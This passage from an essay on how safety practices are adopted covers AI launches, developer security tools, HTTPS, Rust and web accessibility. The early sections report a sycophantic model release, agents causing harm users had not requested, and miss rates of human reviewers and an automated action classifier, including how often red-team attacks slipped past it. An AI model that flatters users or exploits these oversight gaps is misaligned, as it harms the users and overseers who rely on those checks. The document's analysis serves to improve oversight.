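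OpenAI had already adopted many of the practices that safety researchers recommend when it released a sycophantic model update. Its Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy, and staff had discussed the risk for some time, but no evaluation tested for it before launch. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, while automated test results looked good and a small group of users liked the update. OpenAI chose to launch based on the users' response. It finished releasing the update on a Friday, changed the model's instructions on Sunday night to limit the damage and started restoring the old version on Monday.

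OpenAI later promised to treat hallucination, deception and personality problems as reasons to block a launch. It had already been testing for some of these, but mostly to track progress. By its own account, therefore, its adoption of hallucination and deception evaluations had been close to nominal, even though competent people ran real tests.

### When does human approval become a formality?

Asking a person to approve an agent's actions is one of the most common guardrails, but it works only if the person considers the request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of permission requests. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* quotes an earlier company figure of 93%.

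A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped paying attention, because a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of requests if one in 1,000 were dangerous. So Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks, and replaced one permission request in each session with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session, but about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

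Approval fatigue occurs when people get so many requests that they stop reading them closely, and some stop looking at all. A quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. But users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude proposed before starting work. Plans come up less often than commands and are easier to compare with what the user wanted, which probably explains much of the difference.

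Approval is therefore most likely to become a formality when requests are frequent, nearly always harmless and hard to judge from what is on the screen. If the clinic's booking assistant asked a receptionist to confirm every appointment, she would soon approve them without reading. She would be much more likely to catch a mistake if the assistant asked only before cancelling an operation and showed her the patient's name, the date and the message that prompted the request.

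In August 2026 Anthropic began making a different design, "auto mode", the default on several of its plans. A classifier checks each action and blocks those that look destructive or irreversible. It blocked 937 (89%) of the 1,053 dangerous commands that the testers had seen. The testers caught only six of the commands it missed, so adding their approval to the automated check would have raised the total to 943.

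However, the testers were working on a stranger's project, and people may take more care with their own code. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because fewer interruptions let customers run its agents for longer. When Apollo Research attacked the classifier with artificial examples of harmful behaviour, it missed 12% of them, and it still missed 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic itself recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

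Some developers already save their attention for cases like these. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who uses auto mode for all his own coding but reviews each of Claude's actions when it checks other people's work. A company could also test whether its reviewers are still paying attention by occasionally planting a dangerous request with the real action disabled, as Anthropic did.

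### Records and disclaimers

Requests for approval also affect who gets the blame. Anthropic acknowledges that these requests put the burden of review on users, who might face dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. If a command deletes a database, a company can say that the user agreed to it, even if the company's own test would have predicted that almost nobody would notice it.

Documents can shift blame in the same way. "This assistant can make mistakes" is true of every AI product, so it doesn't help a clinic decide whether to buy this one. A record is useful for a decision if someone can read it beforehand and might choose differently as a result. For example, the clinic team might write that its assistant missed three of 300 emergency messages, and that all three described symptoms indirectly. A clinic could then decide to use the assistant only for routine appointments.

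Builders can't rely on general warnings to protect anyone, though the warnings may be legally necessary and remind people that a product has limits. Cheng and colleagues told some participants that sycophantic advice came from an AI system and others that it came from a person, and the advice influenced both groups about equally.

Documenting what a benchmark measures doesn't help if people ignore the documentation. One version of the bias benchmark BBQ asks questions whose answers are clear from the context. Its creators presented this version as a comparison for the ambiguous questions that test for bias, but Ren and colleagues found that Google DeepMind had reported it as a safety measure. Many benchmarks come with even less guidance. In a review by Yu and colleagues, only 34% specified which risks they covered.

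OpenAI's second account of the GPT-4o update was more useful than its first because it gave more detail. The software developer Simon Willison called the first "relatively thin" and, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, compared the second to a good post-mortem of a service outage. The second account explains which evaluations could block a launch, what the testers noticed and why the company overruled them. Another company could use it to look for the same gap in its own tests. However, it came too late to inform the launch, and OpenAI admitted that its original release notes hadn't said enough about what had changed.

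### What would count as effective adoption?

The clearest evidence would be a company delaying a launch because its system failed a safety test. Public examples are scarce, partly because companies seldom announce products they hold back. OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update only after releasing it to the public. The restricted release of Claude Mythos 5.1 is better evidence that testing influenced a decision, although the account comes from Anthropic.

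Changes to a design are easier to find. Apollo told Anthropic which attacks had succeeded, Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and Apollo tried again with attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new classifier caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. This is good evidence of effective adoption, because Anthropic changed the product in response to testing and a second test measured the improvement. It doesn't show how much harm the change prevented in ordinary use.

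Evidence of lower harm rates is the rarest kind. Anthropic examined real Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also leave out every session that wasn't flagged, and an AI model graded the harm. The AI Incident Database can't provide harm rates, because it counts reported incidents but not how often people used each system safely.

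A company could get better evidence by assigning a new safeguard to half its users at random and comparing the rates of harm. This would be slow for a small team. If the clinic assistant mishandles one message in 1,000 and a new safeguard halves that rate, the team would need about 47,000 messages in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. At 1,000 messages a day, that would take about three months, and someone would also have to find the mishandled messages.

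Almost all of this evidence comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which chose what to publish. There is hardly any about downstream developers, so it is impossible to say how often their safety practices change what they release. A team of any size could start by listing its failed tests and noting what it changed in response or who decided to ship anyway. A long list of serious failures with no changes would be strong evidence that the team had adopted the practices only in name.

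## How did security practices spread among software developers?

For decades, software developers have been deciding which security practices to adopt, so the record of their choices is much longer than the one for AI safety. The practices that spread furthest came to take little money or effort, or became automatic, or a company with enough power insisted on them. Persuading developers that security matters seems to have achieved less on its own.

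### What predicts the use of security tools?

Witschey and colleagues studied why so many developers don't use security tools, which search code for weaknesses an attacker could exploit. Like many AI safety practices, these tools are preventive innovations.

The research group first interviewed 42 professional developers. Everyone whose employer required security tools used them. Some of the others saw no need for them because only trusted people would log in to their software. Some interviewees trusted developers with strong online reputations as much as their own colleagues.

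The group then surveyed developers from 14 companies and five mailing lists, and published the results in 2015. Respondents rated their agreement with a series of statements, and the researchers checked which ratings predicted at least occasional use of security tools. The table shows some of the results. The odds ratio is the factor by which the odds of using the tools change with each step up the five-point scale, such as from "agree" to "strongly agree".

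| Statement (shortened) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| I have seen what others do with security tools | 4.46 |
| My superiors expect me to use them | 4.37 |
| They are, or would be, cost-effective | 3.95 |
| They make, or would make, my job easier | 3.62 |
| I know how to try them out | 3.18 |
| My organisation often holds security training | 2.64 |
| Security is very important for the software I work on | 1.49 |

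Suppose a developer who is neutral about whether she knows how to try the tools has a 20% chance of using them, which is odds of 0.25. If she strongly agreed instead, two steps higher on the scale, her odds would be multiplied by 3.18 twice, to about 2.5, or a 72% chance. The same two-step increase on the importance of security would multiply her odds by only 2.2, for a 36% chance.

Seeing other people use security tools was only very slightly more strongly linked to using them than a manager's expectations were. Developers who often heard about the tools from managers were about as likely to use them (2.41) as those who often heard about them from other developers (2.44). The survey therefore supports Rogers's emphasis on peers but doesn't suggest that managers matter less.

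The researchers combined two very different samples. In the 14 companies, 130 of the 194 people who described their tool use said they never or almost never used security tools. To find more users, the researchers advertised on mailing lists for people who used particular security tools and offered a $15 gift card. Many of the replies seemed to come from bots, so they discarded all 313 that took less than five minutes and kept 61. All but two of the remaining respondents used the tools.

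Almost every non-user in the combined data came from a company, while nearly half the users came from a mailing list. Someone who joins a mailing list about a security tool will have seen how other people use it. Some of the apparent influence of peers may therefore only reflect where the researchers found their respondents.

The weak result for the importance of security is harder to attribute to the sampling. People on security mailing lists presumably care more about security than most developers do, so the sampling should have exaggerated this difference too, but the difference was still small.

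Even a perfect sample couldn't show whether developers adopt tools because they see colleagues use them. A developer might start using a tool after watching a colleague, or she might notice her colleague's tool because she already uses one. A company with a strong security team might also both demonstrate the tools and require them, in which case the requirement alone could explain their use. A better test would have experienced users demonstrate a tool to a random half of a company's teams, then count how many people in each half were using it six months later.

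When Witschey and colleagues put all the factors into one statistical model, seeing others use the tools remained the strongest predictor of tool use (3.69). Managers' expectations and all the questions about the importance of security dropped out of the model. Working on software that tools check automatically remained a strong predictor (2.67), though this is partly circular because the survey counted people as users if a tool automatically checked their code. The result still points to another way to spread a practice, in which a company adds the tool to everyone's normal process and no developer has to choose it.

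### Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle

Managers in a large company can spread security practices by ordering staff to adopt them, as happened at Microsoft. In 2001 two worms, Code Red and Nimda, spread around the world partly through flaws in Microsoft's web server software. The research firm Gartner advised businesses hit by both worms to look for alternatives to the software. In January 2002 Bill Gates told all staff in a memo about "trustworthy computing" to put security first when it conflicted with new features. The Windows division then stopped most new development for about two months while some 8,500 people took security training and searched existing code for flaws.

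Two more worms, Slammer and Blaster, caused widespread damage in 2003. In 2004 Microsoft turned its temporary campaign into a permanent set of rules, the Security Development Lifecycle, which most of its products had to follow. Engineers had to take training, work out during design how someone might attack the product, and run tools that check code. Before release, a separate security team reviewed the product and could hold it back, a kind of veto that many AI product teams lack.

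Microsoft reported that Windows Server 2003 had fewer than half as many serious security bulletins in its first year as Windows 2000 had in the same period. The newer version had gone through the two-month campaign but came out before the full lifecycle existed.

The attacks very probably led to the orders, given the timing and the threat to sales. The orders clearly changed how Microsoft released software, since thousands of engineers would not have stopped work on new features without them. It is less certain how much the new rules reduced the number of flaws, because Microsoft had no similar product that skipped the process, and outsiders may not have searched both versions equally hard. Windows Server 2003 also stopped installing the web server by default, which protected many customers even if the code contained just as many flaws.

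Few companies faced the same pressure. *DASP* (Larios-Vargas, Elazhary and colleagues, 2022) summarises earlier research as finding that security often isn't a concern for developers unless their employers or users impose it. But its own interviews with 28 developers and security specialists identified 33 separate drivers of adoption, so an order shouldn't be expected to work without training, time and suitable tools, all of which Microsoft's engineers got.

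### HTTPS and the encrypted web

When a browser loads a page over HTTP, the web's original protocol, anyone on the route between the browser and the website can read or alter the page. HTTPS encrypts the connection and checks that the browser has reached the right site. Netscape introduced HTTPS in the mid-1990s, mainly to protect payments and passwords, and two decades later most page loads still didn't use it.

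A website that wants to use HTTPS needs a certificate, a digital document confirming that a particular encryption key belongs to that site. Organisations called certificate authorities issue them. Aas, Barnes and colleagues calculate in *Let's Encrypt* (2019) that the five largest authorities charged an average of $178 a year for a basic certificate in 2015. Administrators often spent more than an hour installing one and had to repeat the work every year or so. In a 2013 study, only 45% of certificates were correctly configured, and owners failed to renew about 20% of trusted certificates in time.

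Tedious manual work was an obstacle as well as price. A company called StartCom had offered free certificates for non-commercial use since 2011, though it charged to cancel one, but administrators still had to do this work themselves.

Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority that opened to the public in December 2015, made certificates free and automated most of the work of getting them. Software on the website's server proves that it controls the site's address, then fetches, installs and renews the certificate automatically. The certificates last only 90 days, partly to encourage people to automate renewal instead of doing it by hand every three months. Companies that host websites could also turn on HTTPS for all their customers, who didn't need to know what a certificate was. ISRG, the non-profit that runs Let's Encrypt, says that the website builders Squarespace and Shopify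 helped it reach a million certificates a day in 2018 (ISRG, 2025).

The share of page loads using HTTPS rose quickly, as the table shows. The Chrome figures for 2019 come from Aas and colleagues, and those for the other years come from *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025). The global figures come from Let's Encrypt and its staff, who rely largely on Firefox data.

| When | Chrome | Let's Encrypt's global figure |
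|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 30–45% | 39% |
| June 2017 | not given | 58% |
| 2019 | 72–95% | not given |
| Around 2020 | 95–99% | 81% |
| 2025 | little changed | about 80% |

These figures are approximate. *A Note from our Executive Director* (Aas, 2025) gives the 39% starting point, but ISRG elsewhere puts it below 30%. The Chrome ranges reflect differences between operating systems and overstate adoption on the slowest ones, since Chrome on Linux had reached only 84% by 2025. Still, the share at least doubled in about five years in every source. Page loads are a better measure of adoption than the number of certificates issued, because they count connections that people made.

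Let's Encrypt was probably most important for small sites, and it explains less of the rise in secure page loads than its number of certificates suggests. By 2019 it had more certificates in use than all other authorities combined, and more than a third of the million most popular websites used it. But it ranked only fourth when Aas and colleagues counted secure connections made by people testing early versions of Firefox. A few huge websites receive much of the web's traffic, and many of them could easily afford a certificate from another authority.

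Other changes also encouraged websites to adopt HTTPS. In *The encrypted web is coming*, Helme mentions better search rankings, faster pages and browser features such as location as reasons to switch, and says that HTTPS use was already growing before Let's Encrypt launched. Edward Snowden's disclosures about mass surveillance, which began in June 2013, probably persuaded some large companies to encrypt more. The disclosures can't explain the creation of Let's Encrypt, because its founders had merged two earlier projects the month before. Aas claims a leading role for Let's Encrypt in the growth of HTTPS, but not all the credit.

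The websites that still lack HTTPS are some of the best evidence that easy certificates helped HTTPS spread. Getting a trusted certificate is still complicated for sites at private addresses. Millions of home routers, for example, share the address 192.168.0.1, so no certificate authority can confirm who owns it. When private sites are excluded, HTTPS use in Chrome rises from 84% to nearly 97% on Linux and from 95% to 98% on Windows. This difference is what one would expect if the difficulty of getting a certificate were holding private sites back, although their owners also have less reason to switch because the sites face fewer attacks.

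### Browser warnings and deadlines

Browser makers could also put pressure on websites, because browser warnings can drive visitors away. Chrome first marked pages without HTTPS as "Not Secure". *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) explains why this label wasn't enough. Many people didn't notice it, and it appeared only after the browser had made the unsafe connection. It also never appeared when an insecure address immediately redirected to a secure one, even though an attacker could interfere with that first connection.

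In 2022 Google added a setting that makes Chrome ask permission before opening an insecure site, but users had to turn it on themselves. In April 2026 Google planned to switch it on for more than a billion people who had chosen stronger protection, and by October it had done so for everyone. The default version covers public websites but not private addresses.

This warning would have been a nuisance in 2015, when most page loads used HTTP. People who saw it dozens of times a day would have learned to click through it, much as Claude Code's users approve nearly every permission request. When Google tried the new default on a small share of users in 2025, the typical person saw less than one warning a week. Chrome also avoids repeating the warning for insecure sites that someone visits regularly. The earlier spread of HTTPS let Google adopt a strong default without annoying most users.

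The new default was also aimed at the owners of the remaining sites. HTTPS use had barely grown since about 2020, even though certificates were free. Google contacted the companies responsible for the largest number of insecure page loads and found that switching was often not especially hard but, as Thompson and colleagues put it, "simply has not received attention". Making a practice free and easy evidently doesn't reach people who never think about it, but a warning shown to their visitors gives them a reason to.

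Google can also set deadlines for the whole web without any law. In *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), Google announced that from 15 March 2027 Chrome will stop trusting certificates that depend on a widely used older type of authority key. Google wants to move the web towards encryption that future quantum computers can't break. Visitors to a site that misses the deadline will see a full-page warning. Site owners can object, but few can do without visitors who use Chrome.

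The effect of the warnings is harder to measure because the "Not Secure" label spread during the same years as free certificates, search incentives and automatic HTTPS from hosting companies. The October 2026 default is too recent to have produced a clear trend. HTTPS most likely spread because automation made it practical for small sites, hosting companies made it the default for many of them, and browser makers put increasing pressure on the rest.

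HTTPS protects the connection to a website, but the website can still belong to a criminal, even if the padlock symbol may suggest otherwise. Some certificate authorities charged more for certificates that involved checking a company's legal identity, but research found that visitors didn't notice or understand the difference. Major browsers have removed or planned to remove the special markings for these certificates. The extra checks that companies paid for gave their visitors little or no extra protection.

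### Memory-safe languages in Android

C and C++ give programmers direct control over a program's memory. A small mistake can make the program write beyond the space it has set aside, or use memory after releasing it. An attacker can sometimes exploit such a mistake to take over a device. Memory-safe languages prevent most of these errors. Java and Kotlin manage memory automatically. Rust checks the code before it runs, and is fast enough to replace C++ in the core of an operating system.

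Around 2019, Google's Android team began writing more of its new code in memory-safe languages because the cost of dealing with memory errors kept rising. These errors caused 76% of Android's security vulnerabilities that year. The share fell to 24% in 2024 (Google, *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source*, 2024) and below 20% in 2025 (Vander Stoep, *Rust in Android*, 2025). The number of memory vulnerabilities also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025), so the drop in share was not simply due to other kinds of vulnerability becoming more common.

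The team achieved this without replacing most of its old code. The Android Open Source Project's *Memory safety* page describes a complete rewrite as infeasible, because more than 70% of the platform's code was memory-unsafe. Google could leave most of it alone because vulnerabilities are concentrated in new and recently changed code. As code gets older, people find and fix its flaws, and the density of those that remain falls roughly exponentially:

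density after t years = starting density × e^(−t/L)

Here L is the average time that a vulnerability survives. If L is 2.5 years, as in Google's simulation, the density after five years is lower by a factor of e², or about 7.4. A team that starts with 1,000 vulnerabilities and stops adding new ones would have about 135 left after five years, without rewriting any old code. In a study of open-source projects, where vulnerabilities lasted longer, the density fell by a factor of 3.4 over five years, which would leave about 290.

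This made the new languages much easier to adopt. The team could start with one new component instead of stopping work for years to rewrite Android. It also invested in making Rust work alongside existing C++ code.

Rust also offered programmers an immediate benefit. Vander Stoep compares Rust and C++ changes of similar size by Android developers, many of whom use both languages. The team had to undo medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes of those sizes. Rust changes also needed about 20% fewer revisions and spent about 25% less time in review. Rust may not explain the whole difference, because developers might have saved it for easier tasks, or the keenest programmers might have chosen it. Still, even programmers who rarely think about attackers have a reason to like a language that helps them finish work sooner. In the first nine months of 2025, Google's Android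 programmers added slightly more Rust than C++, after subtracting deleted code.

Vander Stoep also estimates that Rust has reduced the density of memory vulnerabilities more than a thousandfold. The team found one potential vulnerability in about five million lines of Rust, compared with a historical rate of about 1,000 per million lines of C and C++. The size of the difference is uncertain because the Rust rate is based on a single flaw, and people have had less time to find flaws in the newer code. But if they found five, Rust's rate would still be about a thousand times lower.

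That one flaw never reached a public release, and another safeguard in Android would have stopped attackers from exploiting it. About 4% of the Rust code is in sections marked "unsafe", where programmers can do things that Rust normally forbids. Rust therefore reduces the need for other protections but does not replace them all.

There is strong evidence that memory-safe languages prevent most errors of this type. It is less clear how much of Android's improvement they caused. The team wrote little Rust until 2023, so Java, Kotlin and other protections must account for much of the early decline. Google says its efforts to make the older code safer may have helped. The improvement also depended on Google controlling its own code and being able to choose the language for new projects, so it doesn't show that independent developers would choose Rust just because they heard about these results.

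### Why developers ignore security warnings

Before changing languages, Google had relied partly on tools that look for mistakes in code developers have already written. It found that teams needed constant pressure to run these tools, sort through the results and fix the mistakes, so much of the code went unchecked.

Static-analysis tools, which examine code without running it, have a similar problem. In 2014, developers used a free one called cppcheck to find a serious flaw in the X server, software that displays windows on many computers. The flaw had been there since 1991. Witschey and colleagues point out that several tools could have found it even before cppcheck appeared in 2009. The developers apparently went years without using a cheap way to find it.

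False alarms are one reason developers ignore warnings from security tools. Suppose a tool produces 200 warnings, of which ten are real, and a developer needs ten minutes to investigate each one. She would spend about 33 hours finding ten problems. If the first 20 warnings are all false, she may well stop before she reaches a real one. Stopping is a reasonable response to a bad tool, but it means she ignores the real warnings too.

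Developers can also struggle to act on correct warnings. NC State University's *Researchers Tackle Issues Surrounding Security Tools for Software Developers* describes a study in which ten developers used a security tool to examine open-source code with known vulnerabilities. The tool often suggested several ways to fix a problem without explaining their advantages and disadvantages, so the developers struggled to choose. It also showed related warnings separately and didn't explain how they were connected. A study of ten people using one tool can't show how common these problems are, but it shows that greater accuracy alone wouldn't solve them.

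Facebook's experience suggests that timing matters at least as much. Its engineers reported in 2019 that they first ran a static-analysis tool over the company's code and gave developers a list of the problems it found. Developers fixed almost none of them, even though the engineers believed that fewer than 20% of the warnings were false. When the company made the tool comment on each change during code review, before the change became part of the product, developers fixed more than 70% of the problems.

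The tool was just as accurate as before, and nobody had to persuade developers that security or reliability had become more important. The warnings now arrived while developers were already thinking about the code and a colleague was about to review it. With the earlier list, a developer had to stop her current work and turn to code that she might have written months ago, or that someone else had written. Facebook didn't run a randomised experiment, and warnings about new code changes may have been easier to fix. But such a large difference at one company, with the same tool, is better evidence of causation than any correlation in the survey by Witschey and colleagues.

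## Why has web accessibility spread so slowly?

HTTPS spread to most of the web within a few years, but web accessibility has barely advanced by the usual measures. Accessibility means making websites usable by people with disabilities, who make up about 16% of the world's population. Almost 96% of popular home pages still have faults that a free tool can find, and developers could fix many of them in minutes. The most likely explanation is that most people who build websites never run into these faults themselves and face few consequences for leaving them unfixed.

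### What accessibility asks of a developer

Suppose a form on a clinic's website has the word "Email" above an empty box. Sighted visitors can see what to type. A blind visitor may use a screen reader, software that reads pages aloud and relies on the page's code to connect the word to the box. If the developer left out that connection, the screen reader may announce only a text box. The developer can fix this with one short piece of code, called a label. HTTP Archive's *Accessibility* (2025), a yearly review based on scans of millions of sites, notes that a label also gives people a larger target, because clicking the word selects the box.

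Colour contrast is a matter of arithmetic:

contrast = (L of the lighter colour + 0.05) / (L of the darker colour + 0.05)

Here L is a colour's brightness, from 0 for black to 1 for white. The pale grey #999999 has an L of about 0.32, so text in that colour on a white page has a contrast of 1.05 / 0.37, or about 2.8. Ordinary text needs at least 4.5, and large text needs 3. A darker grey, #767676, just passes for ordinary text, so the developer only has to change one colour code.

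Both rules come from the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), which the World Wide Web Consortium publishes. The guidelines consist of testable requirements at three levels, A, AA and AAA. Laws usually require AA, which includes both rules.

### What a million home pages show

In 2019, WebAIM, an accessibility organisation at Utah State University, used its automated tool, WAVE, to test the home pages of a million leading websites (WebAIM, 2019), and it has repeated the test every year since. *This, Still Not for Everyone* (Ott, 2026) lists the share of pages that failed each time. The average error counts come from WebAIM's figures. Those for 2022 and 2023 are calculated from the yearly changes it reported.

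| Year | Home pages with detected failures | Average errors per page |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 97.8% | 59.6 |
| 2020 | 98.1% | 60.9 |
| 2021 | 97.4% | 51.4 |
| 2022 | 96.8% | 50.8 |
| 2023 | 96.3% | 50.0 |
| 2024 | 95.9% | 56.8 |
| 2025 | 94.8% | 51.0 |
| 2026 | 95.9% | 56.1 |

WebAIM's *Tolerating Inaccessibility* concludes from the latest rise that the web is less accessible than it was a year ago. Ott suggests that a statistician would see the change in the share of failing pages as normal variation. The change is too big to be sampling error, since 1.1% of a million pages is 11,000 pages. But the list of sites changes from year to year, and the test sometimes changes too. Studio 24, a web agency, notes that these changes may explain part of the rise in 2024. The evidence that the web has made little progress over seven years is therefore stronger than the evidence that it got worse in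 the last year.

Six simple faults make up about 96% of the errors, and they have been the most common every year. The 2025 figures below come from WebAIM (2025) and the 2026 figures from Priority Pixels' *Web accessibility is getting worse according to the 2026 WebAIM Million report*.

| Fault | Home pages in 2025 | Home pages in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Text with too little contrast | 79.1% | 83.9% |
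| Images without a text description | 55.5% | 53.1% |
| Form fields without a label | 48.2% | 51% |
| Links with no text | 45.4% | 46.3% |
| Buttons with no text | 29.6% | 30.6% |
| No stated language, so a screen reader may mispronounce the page | 15.8% | 13.5% |

Low-contrast text accounts for most of the latest rise in errors per page. The average page had 29.6 instances in 2025 and 34 in 2026, while total errors rose by about five.

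Pages also got bigger. The average home page grew 14%, from 1,257 elements (such as images, links and blocks of text) in 2025 to 1,437 in 2026. (Priority Pixels gives 22.5% for a single year, but that matches the growth since 2024.) Errors grew more slowly, so the number of errors per element fell slightly. It has roughly halved since 2019. WebAIM distrusts this measure because developers can lower it by adding invisible structural elements, which leaves visitors facing just as many barriers.

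### What automated tests hide

A page fails WebAIM's test if it has a single detectable error, so a page with 60 errors still fails after 59 are fixed. Suppose every page had 1,000 elements and each element had a 0.5% chance of a fault. The average page would have five faults, and 99.3% of pages would fail. If developers then made half as many mistakes, about 92% would still fail. Real faults cluster on badly built pages, but the share of pages that fail can still fall only slightly when pages improve a lot.

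Some developers have evidently made progress that the average error count doesn't show. WebAIM found that home pages with few errors had been improving for several years, while those with many had been getting worse. In 2025 about a third of home pages had ten or fewer errors.

Automated tools can detect only 25% to 35% of possible accessibility failures, according to WebAIM (2020). A tool can check whether a photograph has a text description, but not whether the description is right. HTTP Archive found that about 8.5% of image descriptions end in a file extension such as ".jpg", probably because software inserted the file's name. One reader of WebAIM's post, who builds tools for people with disabilities, complained that audits ignore cookie pop-ups. Someone who needs 10 to 15 seconds to move a pointer to a button has to do it again for these pop-ups on almost every new site.

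Error counts can also be a poor guide to what a particular person experiences. Huq, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vibe Coding Produce Accessible Websites*, asked three blind people to try websites also tested with automated tools. On a travel site, the tools flagged 25 elements, but each tester reported only two or three problems. On a meal planner, the tools flagged 15 elements and the testers reported between five and ten problems. Low contrast probably explains some of the difference, since it affects people with poor sight but not people who can't see the screen.

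### Why do developers leave simple faults in place?

Many developers have had little training in accessibility. In *CodeA11y*, Mowar, Peng and colleagues (2025) watched 16 developers without such training build web pages with an AI coding assistant. The developers didn't ask the assistant for accessible code, failed to replace placeholder text, and couldn't tell whether the result was accessible. Sixteen people can't represent the profession, but the last problem is serious because developers who can't recognise a fault won't look for a way to fix it.

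Training can't be the whole explanation, though. Free tools identify each of the six common faults and explain how to fix it, and a developer can run one without knowing anything about disability. But developers may see little reason to run one. A form works when they test it with a mouse and a good screen, and a blind customer who can't use it may just leave. WebAIM argues that barriers persist partly because organisations so easily overlook their effect on disabled people. In Rogers's terms, the benefit of fixing them has very low observability.

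Low contrast fits this explanation less well, because sighted developers can see it. They may not mind it, and some designers like pale grey text. Late testing could make the problem worse. Huq and colleagues found the same contrast fault in the menus, recipe cards, planner and shopping list of a single site, which suggests that one early colour choice had spread through the design. Changing that colour on the first day is easy, but changing it just before launch may mean reopening a design that a client has already approved. Scans of finished pages can't show how often this happens.

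Cost is a much better reason for leaving old material inaccessible than for publishing a new home page with three unlabelled boxes. In 2024 the US government gave state and local bodies two or three years to make their websites and apps meet WCAG. The Department of Justice's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) gave them another year, citing universities that needed more staff time and small local governments without technical experts. These bodies had an interest in asking for a delay, but making thousands of old mathematics documents accessible is a large job for a university, and a member of Congress warned the department that AI could not yet do it reliably.

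Developers also inherit faults from one another's code. Few of them write a rotating picture display or a pop-up calendar from scratch when they can add someone else's. In 2025 WebAIM found Slick, a popular picture display, on nearly 69,000 home pages. Those pages averaged 78 errors each, compared with 51 for all pages. Pages that used almost any popular code library also had more errors on average. WebAIM doesn't claim that the libraries caused the errors, since complicated pages use more libraries and have more places for faults. But if the buttons in a popular component have no names, thousands of sites inherit the fault, and their developers may not know about it.

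Even well-meant accessibility fixes can go wrong, including those that use ARIA, a set of code attributes that tell screen readers what an unusual component is and does. A standard web button needs no ARIA, because browsers already make it work with keyboards and screen readers. But if a developer builds a menu out of plain boxes and uses ARIA to label it a menu, visitors will expect it to respond to the keyboard like one, which takes further programming. In 2025, 35% of the ARIA menus WebAIM found created barriers. In 2026, pages with ARIA averaged 59.1 errors, compared with 42 on pages without it, although pages with ARIA also tend to be more complex.

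Ready-made parts can spread good practice just as easily. HTTP Archive found that website builders such as Wix and Squarespace scored considerably better on accessibility than traditional publishing systems such as WordPress, probably, it says, because they limit users to templates and have accessible settings by default. Similarly, Apple has included a screen reader in new iPhones since 2009, and apps made from Apple's standard buttons and text fields work with it largely automatically.

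### What has the law changed?

Private companies in the United States face accessibility lawsuits more than inspections. The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 bans discrimination by businesses open to the public, but the Justice Department has never set a technical standard for their websites, and in 2017 it withdrew its plan to do so. Launey and Vu (2026), of the law firm Seyfarth, counted 3,117 website accessibility lawsuits in federal courts in 2025, 27% more than the year before. UsableNet's *2025 Year End Digital Accessibility Lawsuit Report* (2025) counts more than 5,000 in federal and state courts combined, but reports a slight fall in federal cases. UsableNet sells accessibility services, and the two counts clearly use different methods.

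Even 5,000 lawsuits, each against a different site in WebAIM's million, would have reached only 0.5% of the owners that year. A few law firms bring a large share of the cases. Barclay Damon's *Website Accessibility Lawsuits*, a warning to businesses, names one firm that has filed more than 3,000 and two others that have each filed more than 2,600. An owner might reasonably see a lawsuit as bad luck to insure against rather than a reason to make the site accessible. A company that is sued can also settle and fix only the problems named in the complaint.

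HTTP Archive considers legal enforcement and the threat of lawsuits the strongest drivers of accessibility, because American sites score best. That is plausible, but private lawsuits are probably not the main reason for those scores. In WebAIM's 2025 data, Canadian addresses averaged 35.2 errors, close to the 32.8 for addresses ending in .us, even though the wave of lawsuits arose under American law.

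The European Accessibility Act has applied since 28 June 2025. It covers private companies in areas such as online shopping, travel and banking, and the technical standard behind it refers to WCAG. HTTP Archive found no dramatic improvement in European sites that year, but it checked within months of the deadline, and the law allows transitional periods for some existing services. Agiledrop's *Web accessibility just got worse, a year into EAA enforcement* (2026) treats WebAIM's latest figures as evidence that progress hasn't held. Those figures come from a February 2026 scan, only about eight months after the deadline, and most of the sites scanned aren't European. A fairer test would compare European shops with similar shops elsewhere, before and after the law took effect.

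Public-sector sites are the clearest success. US government home pages with .gov addresses averaged 19.6 accessibility errors in 2025, 62% fewer than the average page. British government sites averaged 94% on Google's automated accessibility score, compared with about 85% for the typical site. Public bodies have had legal accessibility duties for years, and some countries monitor them publicly. They also share tested components. A British official who needs a form can take one from the government's design system with the labels already in place, which is less work than building an accessible form from scratch.

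Part of this advantage comes from the kind of site. Government pages rarely carry advertising, which is associated with more errors, and few are shops, the category with the most errors. Government sites have still followed the wider trend, with their worldwide average rising from 37.2 errors in 2025 to 42.4 in 2026, according to GPSJ, a public-sector journal. High automated scores don't guarantee compliance. Dutch government sites have scored as high as 98% on Google's test, but only 60% of the almost 9,000 Dutch sites and apps on an official dashboard meet their legal requirements.

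Outside government, nothing has linked the accessibility rules to the free tools for checking sites. Free checkers help only people who run them, and people who don't expect the law to be enforced don't worry about breaking it. Browsers warn visitors when a site lacks HTTPS, but not when a form doesn't work with a screen reader.

### Overlays: compliance without repair

Website owners who do worry about a lawsuit can buy an accessibility overlay, which is code from another company that adds a menu where visitors can enlarge the text or change the colours. Many overlays also try to repair faults as the page loads, for instance by guessing a missing image description, without changing the website's own code.

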